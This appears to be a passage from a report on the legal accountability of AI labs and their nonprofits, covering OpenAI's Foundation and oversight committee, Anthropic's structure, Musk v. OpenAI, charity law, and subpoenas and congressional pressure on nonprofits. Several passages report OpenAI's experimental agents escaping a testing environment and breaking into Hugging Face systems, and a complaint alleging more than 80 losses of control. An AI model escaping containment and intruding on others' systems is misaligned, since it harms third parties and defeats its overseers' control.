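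Competition also limits the trustees, because any replacement directors they appoint would face the same rivals. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the core of Anthropic's business plan is building AI that improves AI, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic also does not intend to slow development on its own.

Weiss is just as doubtful about capping profits, as OpenAI once did. Large technology companies often invest in AI start-ups to get early access to the technology or to win customers for their own products, and a cap on returns does not limit those gains. A cap may even make investors less patient, because it gives them less reason to support stricter safety standards that cost money now and pay off only by making the company far more valuable later.

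The best argument for a protective structure is that it can change a lab's bargaining with investors, even if it cannot decide every outcome. In an ordinary listed company without a controlling owner, impatient shareholders can vote out a cautious board. At Anthropic they have to persuade the founders or the trustees, or sell their shares. A large investor can still threaten to withhold money, but by Mowshowitz's estimate Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it listed, so it could hold out for some time.

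Threats to leave are also more credible in some disputes than in others. Employees may well walk out over the dismissal of a popular chief executive, but few would resign over a three-month release delay, and a cloud provider would be unlikely to cancel a contract worth billions over one. Trustees and their directors therefore have more room to insist on a delay or more testing than to stop the company from building frontier models at all. Legal control can also matter after a board loses a fight with the staff, as OpenAI's had before its restructuring. State attorneys general could still win concessions in 2025 because a charity legally controlled the company.

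Weiss agrees with McDonnell and Rozenshtein that PBC status does little by itself, but they draw different lessons for policy. Weiss wants officials to examine who actually holds power in each company before they rely on its structure or step in to preserve it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein are more willing to experiment, though they say it is too early to judge the hybrid forms. Among other ideas, they suggest letting employees or AI safety organisations appoint some directors. Directors appointed from outside might still know too little to challenge the founders. They also raise the possibility of a federal charter for AI developers, which a lab's founders and staff could not vote away. A regulator could then set governance rules for every lab and revoke the charter of one that behaved unsafely.

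## Who can hold a nonprofit to account

The public usually has less direct power over a nonprofit than shareholders have over a listed company. Shareholders can usually vote and take the company to court for neglecting its purpose, while the public depends mostly on a few officials to act for it. Not For Private Gain quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2017 that he wanted OpenAI to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole", but the public has no vote at OpenAI and generally cannot sue it for neglecting its purpose.

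### What shareholders can do and the public cannot

Someone who bought one Anthropic share for $83 in November 2026 can vote it, sell it the same day, and sue if the prospectus was misleading. Federal law requires the company to publish quarterly accounts and an audited annual report, and to announce certain major events within four business days.

These powers have limits. Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else on most matters. Shareholders also mostly use their rights to protect their money, so a company that is fully accountable to them may still be careless with other people's safety.

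A charity's intended beneficiaries usually have even less power. The people an AI policy institute hopes to protect have no shares to sell and do not elect its directors, who in most charities choose their own successors. If these people think the institute has become lazy or too friendly with the labs, they can complain, but the board can ignore them.

| | Shareholder in a listed company | Donor to a charity | Member of the public |
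|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | Yes, unless insiders hold most of the votes | No, unless the bylaws allow it | No |
| Suing over mismanagement | Yes, with conditions | Rarely, unless the gift agreement allows it | Almost never |
| Leaving | Can sell the shares | Can stop giving, but seldom gets past gifts back | Not applicable |
| Seeing the accounts | Quarterly reports and an audited yearly one | Form 990, plus whatever the gift agreement requires | Form 990 |

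### Who may sue a charity

A court will hear a case only from someone with standing, the right to bring that case. A customer who paid for a broken machine has standing because the customer lost money. If an AI safety charity wastes its grants, it is hard to find anyone with standing, because the donors gave their money away and no member of the public was entitled to a share of it. Judges also worry that charities would spend their donations on lawyers if anyone who disliked their work could sue.

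Even large donors can lack standing to sue. In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), a foundation had paid for scholarships in medical subjects, and the university later closed its nursing school. Connecticut's highest court held that the foundation could not sue over the use of its money because it had not reserved that right when it made the gift. But in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001), a New York appeals court let a donor's widow, acting for his estate, sue a hospital over his $10 million gift for treating alcoholism.

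Under California's nonprofit code, a charity's directors and officers can sue over a breach of charitable trust. People with a contractual or property interest in the assets can also sue, as can the attorney general and anyone the attorney general authorises to sue on the state's behalf. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), outvoted trustees sued to stop their college from giving up osteopathy, the kind of medicine it existed to teach. The California Supreme Court allowed the suit, partly because an attorney general may not hear of wrongdoing inside a charity or have time to pursue it.

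A single dissenting director can therefore have more influence than their one vote gives them, at least in California. It is less clear whether a director of the OpenAI Foundation could use this rule, because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation.

Everyone else has to persuade the attorney general to act. When OpenAI planned to end nonprofit control, a group of nonprofits used a petition, published by the San Francisco Foundation, to ask California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The office was already looking into the matter, and in December 2024 a deputy attorney general had asked OpenAI how it meant to transfer its assets, citing a "responsibility to protect assets held in charitable trust" (The Markup, 2025).

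An attorney general has strong powers over charities but many other duties, and nobody can force the office to bring a case. Aprill and Chan Loui, in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, warn that state and federal regulators have depleted budgets and will struggle to intervene effectively. OpenAI is famous enough to get attention anyway, but a policy institute with twelve staff could drift from its purpose for years without hearing from a state official.

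The IRS can tax excessive pay or revoke a charity's exemption, but it cannot appoint better directors. It examines well under 1% of exempt organisations' returns each year. Anyone can send it a complaint, but because of tax secrecy, the person who complained usually never learns the outcome.

### What Form 990 shows, and when

Form 990 is the main document the public gets, and a charity must give a copy to anyone who asks. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects OpenAI's returns from 2016 on. The form covers income, spending, senior staff's pay, larger grants and links to other organisations. Readers can use it to check whether a charity pays its director three times what similar groups pay, or spends most of its money on fundraising.

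A charity's annual tax return becomes public late. If its fiscal year ends in December, the charity has until mid-May to file and can get an automatic extension to mid-November. Sam Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 on November 17, 2025, the last day of the extended period, because November 15 fell on a Saturday. A payment made in January 2024 could have stayed out of public view for 22 months, until after OpenAI had completed its restructuring.

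The 2024 return also gives a poor picture of the nonprofit. It shows one employee, $691,271 in revenue and $14.7 million in assets. The nonprofit controlled a company that investors valued at about $150 billion in October 2024, but the return did not value the nonprofit's interest in the company on that scale. OpenAI did list some of the company's work among the nonprofit's accomplishments, including the free release of its o1-mini model.

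No one outside OpenAI had to check the figures, either. OpenAI reported having no independently audited accounts for the year, either its own or as part of a group. California requires an audit only from charities with at least $2 million in yearly revenue, excluding government grants. If OpenAI Group lists on the stock market, its shareholders will get far more reliable information about the company than the public got from the charity's returns.

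OpenAI also reported that eight of its nine directors were independent. The form's definition of independence depends mainly on whether directors receive pay from the organisation or have certain dealings with it. By September 2026 the board had ten members, and Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Both counts can be right because a director who runs one of OpenAI's customers may still meet the form's definition. Charity rating sites have similar limits. Charity Navigator gives OpenAI full marks for having a records retention policy, which is sensible but doesn't show whether the board would stop a dangerous release.

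### The power of large donors

A large donor can get much more information than the public tax return provides. Suppose an AI policy institute spends $3 million a year and one foundation provides $1.8 million of it. The foundation can pay in yearly instalments, ask for quarterly accounts, request a seat on the board and decline to renew the grant. The institute would lose 60% of its budget if the foundation stopped funding it, and the field has few other large funders, so the foundation can hold it to account without having standing to sue.

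Donors probably supervise most small AI governance nonprofits more closely than anyone else does. But this makes the nonprofits accountable to the donor, and the public benefits only as far as the donor wants what the public wants. A funder with shares in an AI company could discourage criticism of that company without mentioning it in a grant agreement.

Donors can influence a charity by threatening to stop giving only while it needs their money. OpenAI's nonprofit received $5 million in gifts in 2023 and $4,433 in 2024, and no donor could have changed its behaviour this way. Its wealth now depends on the value of OpenAI's shares, so investors' confidence matters to it much more than donors' does.

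### Musk v. OpenAI

In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders in federal court, relying on his position as a donor. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left in 2018. He later added Microsoft as a defendant. He mainly argued that his gifts created a charitable trust because he gave them to a charity that would develop AI for the public. He said OpenAI broke that trust by using what it built with his money to enrich insiders and Microsoft.

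One of the usual arguments against letting donors sue is that a donor who claims to be protecting a charity may seriously harm it. Musk, an OpenAI donor who also ran a competitor, xAI, sought $134 billion in his suit, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). OpenAI told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the suit sought more than $100 billion from its nonprofit foundation and would effectively cripple it, The American Bazaar reported.

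California's attorney general declined to join the case in April 2025, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood Musk's takeover bid, and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its existing nonprofit structure. The state negotiated its own agreement with OpenAI that October.

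The three-week trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had the final decision. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims.

The time limit for this kind of suit generally starts running when the person suing knew, or should have known, the facts behind the claim. OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, more than five years before Musk filed his federal suit. Donors often hope that a charity will correct its course, and they can lose the right to sue while they wait. California gives its attorney general longer, generally ten years, to enforce a charitable trust, so the state could have sued over events that were too old for Musk to sue over.

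The dismissal left the most important questions for other donors without a final answer:

- Did the conversations and emails around Musk's gifts create a charitable trust, or were they ordinary gifts to a charity with a broad purpose?
- If they did create a trust, how far may a donor enforce it when the attorney general has chosen not to?
- Did OpenAI break any such trust, in 2019 or later?
- What could a court order without damaging the charity it meant to protect?

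The judge let the case go to trial rather than dismissing it for lack of standing. That gives future donors some encouragement, but a trial judge's view does not bind other courts. On appeal, Musk would have to overturn the finding about the deadline before a higher court had reason to consider the other issues.

A donor who wants to be able to enforce a gift is safer with a signed agreement than relying on the law to settle these questions. The agreement should name the purpose, require regular reports and give the donor a right to sue. It could also say where the money goes if the charity changes course. A small charity may accept such terms gladly, but ten different agreements could leave it unable to respond when AI policy changes.

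Musk lost, but the case revealed information that no tax return had. OpenAI's directors had to answer questions under oath, and lawyers obtained internal documents. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* says this evidence showed a pattern of self-dealing. It cites a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares, and OpenAI's talks to buy power from Helion Energy, in which Altman had a stake of about $1.7 billion. Owning shares in a supplier is not in itself unlawful, and a board can handle the conflict by keeping the owner out of the decision. But before the trial, outsiders had little way of knowing what conflicts the board faced.

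### The OpenAI Foundation's first year of oversight

The trial also produced the best public evidence that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its questions before a final review had held up a release on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company.

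Sworn testimony that the charity's committee twice asked OpenAI to wait deserves some weight, and nothing comparable is public about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the quoted testimony leaves out which models were delayed, when, for how long and why. OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the 2025 restructuring.

In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental AI agents got out of a testing environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in the weeks before. Not For Private Gain argues that the incident was foreseeable and asks whether the company considered only its mission when making safety decisions, as the 2025 terms require. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee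 its investigation.

The committee's known powers are poorly suited to this kind of danger. It can stop the release of a finished model, but the agents in July were running on models still in development. It can also review safety practices during development, but its part-time members can do that only if somebody tells them what is happening inside the company.

It matters who works for the committee. The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and by September it still had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that any of the Foundation's staff worked on overseeing OpenAI. OpenAI has to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, so the committee may be getting help from OpenAI's own employees and relying on the people it oversees to report their own wrongdoing.

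Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, gave critics more reason to worry at the trial. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That was a reasonable answer to a question about research, but the Foundation's board, which Taylor leads, is also supposed to check whether the company ensures safety.

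In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, both of which are OpenAI customers. On September 9 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board only. He and Kolter are now the only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who do not also sit on the company's board.

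Christiano knows the technical subject well and can ask questions that a banker might not think of. The *OpenAI Report Card* treats his appointment as closer to public relations because it came during an outcry over safety, and the timing does look convenient. Still, although two directors who object to releasing a model cannot outvote nine who want to release it, the two now have each other's support and a reputation outside OpenAI that would lend weight to a resignation.

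OpenAI defends the shared boards by saying that the two organisations have the same mission and interests. "The more OpenAI succeeds as a company," Taylor wrote when OpenAI announced the restructuring, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth. This argument holds for the Foundation's grants but is weak on safety, because a delay that protects the public can lower the value of the shares. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundations created from California's health insurers in the 1990s had separate boards for this reason, while OpenAI and its Foundation are tied together "at the ankles".

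OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports on incidents such as the one in July and has strengthened its safeguards. In August, it also paused some work on its Astra models until it could move that work to more secure systems. These are substantial steps, though it is not public whether the Foundation required any of them.

Outsiders can verify little about OpenAI's compliance with the 2025 agreements. Not For Private Gain, whose members include lawyers who had followed the deal closely for more than a year, listed twenty commitments in the agreements and in September rated OpenAI "compliant" on only five. It rated eight more "presumed compliant", generally because it knew of nothing to suggest otherwise, and three "potentially noncompliant". The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due, and Christiano's appointment has since settled one of them.

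The agreements require the company to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, with the first due in autumn 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the report how it defines a "safety and security" decision, when the committee has used its powers and whether those powers would survive a stock-market listing. The company writes the report about itself, but a false statement in it would at least give an attorney general something specific to pursue.

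### $167 billion in assets and $41 million in grants

The Foundation's first tax return since the restructuring became public in December 2026. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), reported that the Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It began that year with about $14 million on hand. It is now the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the biggest private foundations.

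The OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The rights are presumably the warrant from the 2025 deal. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or roughly 2.5 cents for every $100 it held at the end of the year. Nearly all of that money came from a $40.5 million round announced in December.

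Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation files as a public charity, so it has no minimum payout. A private foundation with $167 billion would have to pay out at least 5%, or $8.35 billion, a year. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring, which some commentators had doubted.

Comparing $41 million with $8.35 billion is also unfair to the Foundation, because it held the new stake for only the last 65 days of 2025. Under the payout rules, the value of an asset held for part of a year is reduced in proportion to the time it was held. A private foundation in its place would have had to pay out 5% of about $29.7 billion, or roughly $1.5 billion, by the end of 2026. It might have owed less if it could show that it held the shares directly for its charitable purpose, since the rules exclude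 such assets.

The Foundation's giving grew quickly in 2026, though it probably still falls short of that figure. In March it said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation has $190 billion. For 2026, when the Foundation held the stake all year, a private foundation with that much would have to pay out about $9.5 billion by the end of 2027.

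Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, called the 2025 grants "an embarrassingly small amount". Critics add that OpenAI's own leaders expect AGI soon, so money for dealing with its effects should be most useful now. The best reply is that the Foundation's wealth is mostly shares in an unlisted company, which it would have to sell to spend $8 billion a year. It also had barely any staff until March, so it would probably have spent such a sum badly. These reasons justify slow spending in the first year more than they would in the third.

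Keeping the shares is also risky. If OpenAI's value halved, the Foundation would lose more than $80 billion, far more than it has pledged to all its causes. The coalition Eyes on OpenAI therefore wants it to spread its investments. But selling shares would reduce the Foundation's share of the votes, which new investment is already diluting. Not For Private Gain calculates that OpenAI's March 2026 funding round may have cut the stake from 26% to 22.3%. At that level, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take the votes of about 86% of the other shares, down from about 90%.

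Reclassifying the OpenAI Foundation as a private foundation would force it to pay out more, but the 20% limit on business holdings could then end the nonprofit control that the attorneys general fought to keep. Requiring a minimum payout while keeping a charity in control of OpenAI would take a new rule or a voluntary promise from the board.

A Foundation grant may also benefit OpenAI's company. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying from their own corporate funds. If OpenAI's company would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's gift saved the company money and added little for workers. But one of the 2025 grants, for $450,000, went to PICO California, a member of Eyes on OpenAI. PICO said it would keep pressing the Foundation and that the grant placed no restrictions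 on advocacy beyond the ordinary rules for charities.

### California's lawsuit of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the July incident and others like it. The state says they misled the public about their safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper control. According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

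Bonta supervises charities, and a year earlier he had negotiated terms to keep this one in control of its company. But the caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only two laws, and neither concerns charities. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other law covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. In the introduction, the office says AI developers must work safely "like any business". The state could have written almost the same complaint against a lab with no nonprofit in its structure.

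Other authorities have taken the same approach. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's Office also relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded safety documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, despite their different structures. The commission's consumer protection powers generally do not cover true nonprofits, so a company faces one more consumer protection regulator than a charity does.

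California had practical reasons to choose consumer law. To win under charity law, the state would probably have to show that the Foundation's directors failed in their duties, and courts give directors wide discretion. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can win by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, even if every director meant well. Bonta may also be reluctant to argue in court that the Foundation's oversight has failed, since that would cast doubt on his own agreement. The Economic Security Project, a member of Eyes on OpenAI, has already pressed him to revisit that agreement.

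Charity law is still useful. The caption also doesn't cite SB 53, California's AI safety law, but the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state bring in breaches of other statutes. Bonta could still file a separate case about the Foundation's duties, and the threat of charity law kept the nonprofit in control in 2025. But when OpenAI's models caused harm outside the company, the state first used laws that apply to everyone.

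The remedies also fit a business better than a charity. The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of profits, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements, and reach much larger sums. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of money meant for the public.

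OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has found, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Under the 2025 agreement, the attorney general was supposed to have regular meetings with the leaders of both the Foundation and the company. If the complaint is right, even the official with the most power over the charity could not find out what had happened without going to court.

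## Legal and political pressure on nonprofits

Nonprofits that criticise AI companies can face demands for their records. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. In 2026 members of Congress claimed that foreign money was funding campaigns against data centres, and some wanted the groups to lose their tax exemption.

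### Why a small nonprofit is easier to pressure

A large company has staff lawyers who routinely handle subpoenas, while a policy group with three employees has to find a lawyer, search its own records and put other work aside. If a lawyer charges $800 an hour and needs 60 hours to review a subpoena, write objections and negotiate, the bill is $48,000. The Midas Project, a watchdog group whose founder is its only employee, took in less than $75,000 in the year before OpenAI's subpoenas arrived.

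A three-person start-up would struggle with that bill too, but it has no tax exemption to lose. When the government questions a charity's exemption, donors and foundations may withhold money until the matter is settled, even if the charity has done nothing wrong. Many nonprofits also depend on donors who want privacy. A lab engineer who donates to one of the lab's critics may stop if the lab's lawyers could obtain the donor list.

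### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, identified seven recipients:

- the Midas Project, which had helped publish a long critical report called The OpenAI Files
- Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff that worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
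- Ekō, a campaign group
- the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity
- the San Francisco Foundation, which had petitioned California's attorney general over OpenAI's charitable assets

Encode and Delaware's attorney general had each filed a "friend of the court" brief in the Musk case. Such a brief lets an outsider offer a view on a legal question without becoming a party. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later joined its critics, said that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed nothing. *OpenAI #15*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, includes his comments and the full list of requests to Encode.

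Several of the nine requests to Encode were about Musk, including any gifts from him and any coordination with him or with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Others were much broader. OpenAI asked for the name of every funder, with the date and amount of each gift, and for all documents about OpenAI's governance. It also asked for all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI" while California's legislature was still debating the bill. According to Field, OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills, including one that might have stopped OpenAI's restructuring.

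Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that in practice he would have had to list every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. Some sources for The OpenAI Files had spoken in confidence.

OpenAI said it was looking for hidden funding by competitors. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in rival companies "worth billions of dollars", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine step and said lawyers usually first ask for "all" documents, then negotiate a narrower set. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

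OpenAI had some reason to suspect Musk. He had tried to buy its assets, and OpenAI accuses him of running a smear campaign through intermediaries. He had also given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But the evidence linking him to other groups was thin. OpenAI suspected a link between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the house said the company's name came from the street's old name.

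Encode and the Midas Project denied receiving money from Musk. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with him. Page said Encode's brief already included information about its funding, though Kwon said Encode had not fully disclosed that funding.

OpenAI could have tested its suspicion with only the requests about Musk. Kwon is right that lawyers often start with broad requests, but a group with three staff has to pay to negotiate a narrower one. The journalist Timothy Lee, who said he had never seen a company behave this way in 20 years of covering such cases, thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. That would make the subpoenas less sinister, but the nonprofits would still face the same legal bills for answering them.

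The court was also concerned about how much OpenAI was asking for. A judge had allowed it to seek evidence about Musk's takeover bid, but said in August 2025 that the court was reconsidering after seeing what OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on August 29 a magistrate judge at least temporarily blocked further requests about the bid and any part Meta played in it.

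Encode objected to its subpoena and handed over no documents. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had not replied (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Pro bono lawyers saved Encode thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands.

Johnston also avoided handing over everything OpenAI had asked for, but then found that no insurer would sell the Midas Project legal insurance. At least one insurer cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. A watchdog group publishes criticism of wealthy companies, so without insurance, even one meritless defamation suit could close it.

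Objections also came from inside OpenAI, which a charity controlled throughout this episode. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

### Congress looks for foreign money

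On July 21, 2026, Representative Lance Gooden and five other House members asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that try to influence US policy on AI. Their letter, which the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) published, makes three main allegations:

- Chinese and Russian state media attack American AI infrastructure and export controls while their own governments invest heavily in AI.
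- Nonprofits with foreign-linked funding campaign against AI infrastructure.
- Neville Roy Singham, an American former technology executive who lives in Shanghai, influences the debate through a network of left-wing nonprofits and the Party for Socialism and Liberation.

The six members relied mainly on two reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, along with Fox News stories and an OpenAI report on Chinese influence operations. OpenAI has an interest in the debate because it needs new data centres, though that doesn't make its findings wrong. The letter does not accuse any AI safety group.

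The members wanted the department to check whether advocates should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. This law generally covers people who do political work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, party, company or individual. Foreign funding does not by itself require registration. According to *Congressional Investigations*, a tracker from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Senator Tom Cotton had asked for a similar investigation in June and noted that no organisation in Singham's network had yet been charged under the Act.

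The House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, had been pursuing the same network since 2025. In April 2026 its chairman, Jason Smith, and the chairman of the House's China committee asked the Treasury and the IRS to examine tax-exempt groups with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations* (2026). On the day of Gooden's letter, Smith sent subpoenas to three organisations. The House Ways and Means Committee (2026) gives these figures for payments from Singham's donor-advised fund:

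| Organisation | Type | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The People's Forum | Activist group | Over $22 million | 2017 to 2022 |
| Tricontinental | Research institute | Over $16 million | 2017 to 2022 |
| BreakThrough News | News site | $1,098,000 | 2022 to 2023 |

Smith took the figures from a Fox News report. In his letters he said he wanted to learn whether tax law adequately addresses foreign influence that reaches a charity through intermediaries. In an interview for NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*, he said that Chinese money was paying for protests against data centres "because China wants to win computational dominance".

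The payments are good evidence that Singham funded these groups, but they do not show that China's government directed how the groups used the money. They do even less to explain opposition to data centres. About seven in ten Americans oppose having one built near them, according to a Gallup poll cited by NOTUS, and many complain about electricity bills. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who agrees that the country needs more data centres, said that pretending this anxiety is fake is "the surest path to failure".

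BreakThrough News and The People's Forum accused the committee of McCarthyism and of violating the First Amendment, according to *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’* (Dorgan, 2026). In October the committee wrote to all three organisations again and appeared to threaten to make their staff testify.

A nonprofit has fewer legal options against Congress than against a company. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a nonprofit could not sue members of Congress to block a subpoena for its bank records. A group that Congress subpoenas directly usually has to comply, negotiate, or refuse and risk prosecution for contempt.

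The inquiries widened in September, when the House science committee wrote to the Sierra Club, 350.org and other campaign groups about foreign influence on AI and energy policy. Two weeks later, ICNL reports, the Ways and Means and China committees asked the IRS to investigate allegedly Chinese-linked nonprofits over their funding and for "peddling disinformation campaigns against U.S. data center construction".

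None of these letters went to an AI safety group, but these groups have some reason to worry. Several want to slow parts of AI development, and some openly take foreign money. METR has a contract with the European AI Office and support from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Both arrangements are lawful and involve friendly governments, but a hostile committee could describe METR as a foreign-funded group that holds back American AI.

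### How a charity loses its exemption

The IRS decides whether to revoke a nonprofit's tax exemption, and members of Congress can only ask it to investigate. Federal law bars the president, White House staff and most cabinet members from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, but the ban does not cover members of Congress.

Revocation usually takes place in these steps:

1. The IRS examines the charity's records and activities.
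2. If it finds a serious violation, it sends the charity a report proposing revocation. The charity generally has 30 days to appeal to a separate office within the IRS.
3. If the appeal fails, the IRS sends a final letter and announces the revocation publicly.
4. The charity then has 90 days to ask the US Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington to overturn the decision.

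The charity can lose much of its income while it waits for the court. If the court rules against it, an individual who gave during the case can deduct at most $1,000 of those gifts. A donor considering a $50,000 gift would risk losing nearly the whole deduction. Many foundations would also stop giving, because they would have to supervise any grant much more closely. The organisation can continue as a taxable nonprofit, but an AI policy institute that depends on foundations might not survive long enough to win.

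Foreign funding alone is not a ground for revoking a nonprofit's tax exemption. Nina Olson, who heads the Center for Taxpayer Rights, told NOTUS that the government would probably have to link the groups to terrorism. That route is faster because the law automatically suspends the exemption of any organisation the government designates as terrorist. The organisation cannot challenge the suspension in a tax case and has to fight the designation instead. Olson may underestimate the IRS's other options. It could also try to show that a group supported candidates or mainly served private interests, but it would need evidence about the group's own conduct.

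### The IRS controversy of 2013

In 2013 the IRS admitted that it had singled out applications for tax exemption because of groups' names and political themes. Its staff had kept a list of terms that triggered closer review, including "Tea Party", "Patriots" and "9/12", which were common in the names of conservative groups. From April 2010 to April 2012, the IRS approved only four applications from groups with those names. It apparently refused none, but kept the rest waiting.

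The IRS also asked some applicants for their donors' names, and others for copies of everything they had handed out at meetings. Some groups under review had done work that looked like campaigning, such as distributing material for a presidential candidate, so part of the scrutiny had a legitimate basis.

People still disagree about how one-sided the IRS's selection was. A Treasury inspector general found in 2017 that the IRS had used both liberal and conservative terms between 2004 and 2013. The list included "progressive" and "occupy", as well as "open source software". Republicans on the House Oversight Committee had concluded in an earlier report that conservative groups faced far more scrutiny. The Justice Department closed its investigation in 2015 without bringing charges. Two years later the government settled with more than 400 conservative groups for an undisclosed sum and apologised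 to 41 others in a separate case.

The FBI reported finding no evidence of "enemy hunting" in the episode. Overworked officials had to apply a vague test to a growing number of applications, and they used applicants' names as a shortcut. In one respect this is more worrying for AI groups, because IRS staff looking for groups that spread disinformation about data centres could do the same without any order from a politician. Either party can also apply pressure. Democratic senators urged the IRS in 2012 to police political spending by 501(c)(4)s, and Republicans now want it to investigate opponents of data centres.

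A new 501(c)(4) is less exposed to this kind of delay today because, unlike a new charity, it generally does not have to wait for approval.

### Donor privacy after *Bonta*

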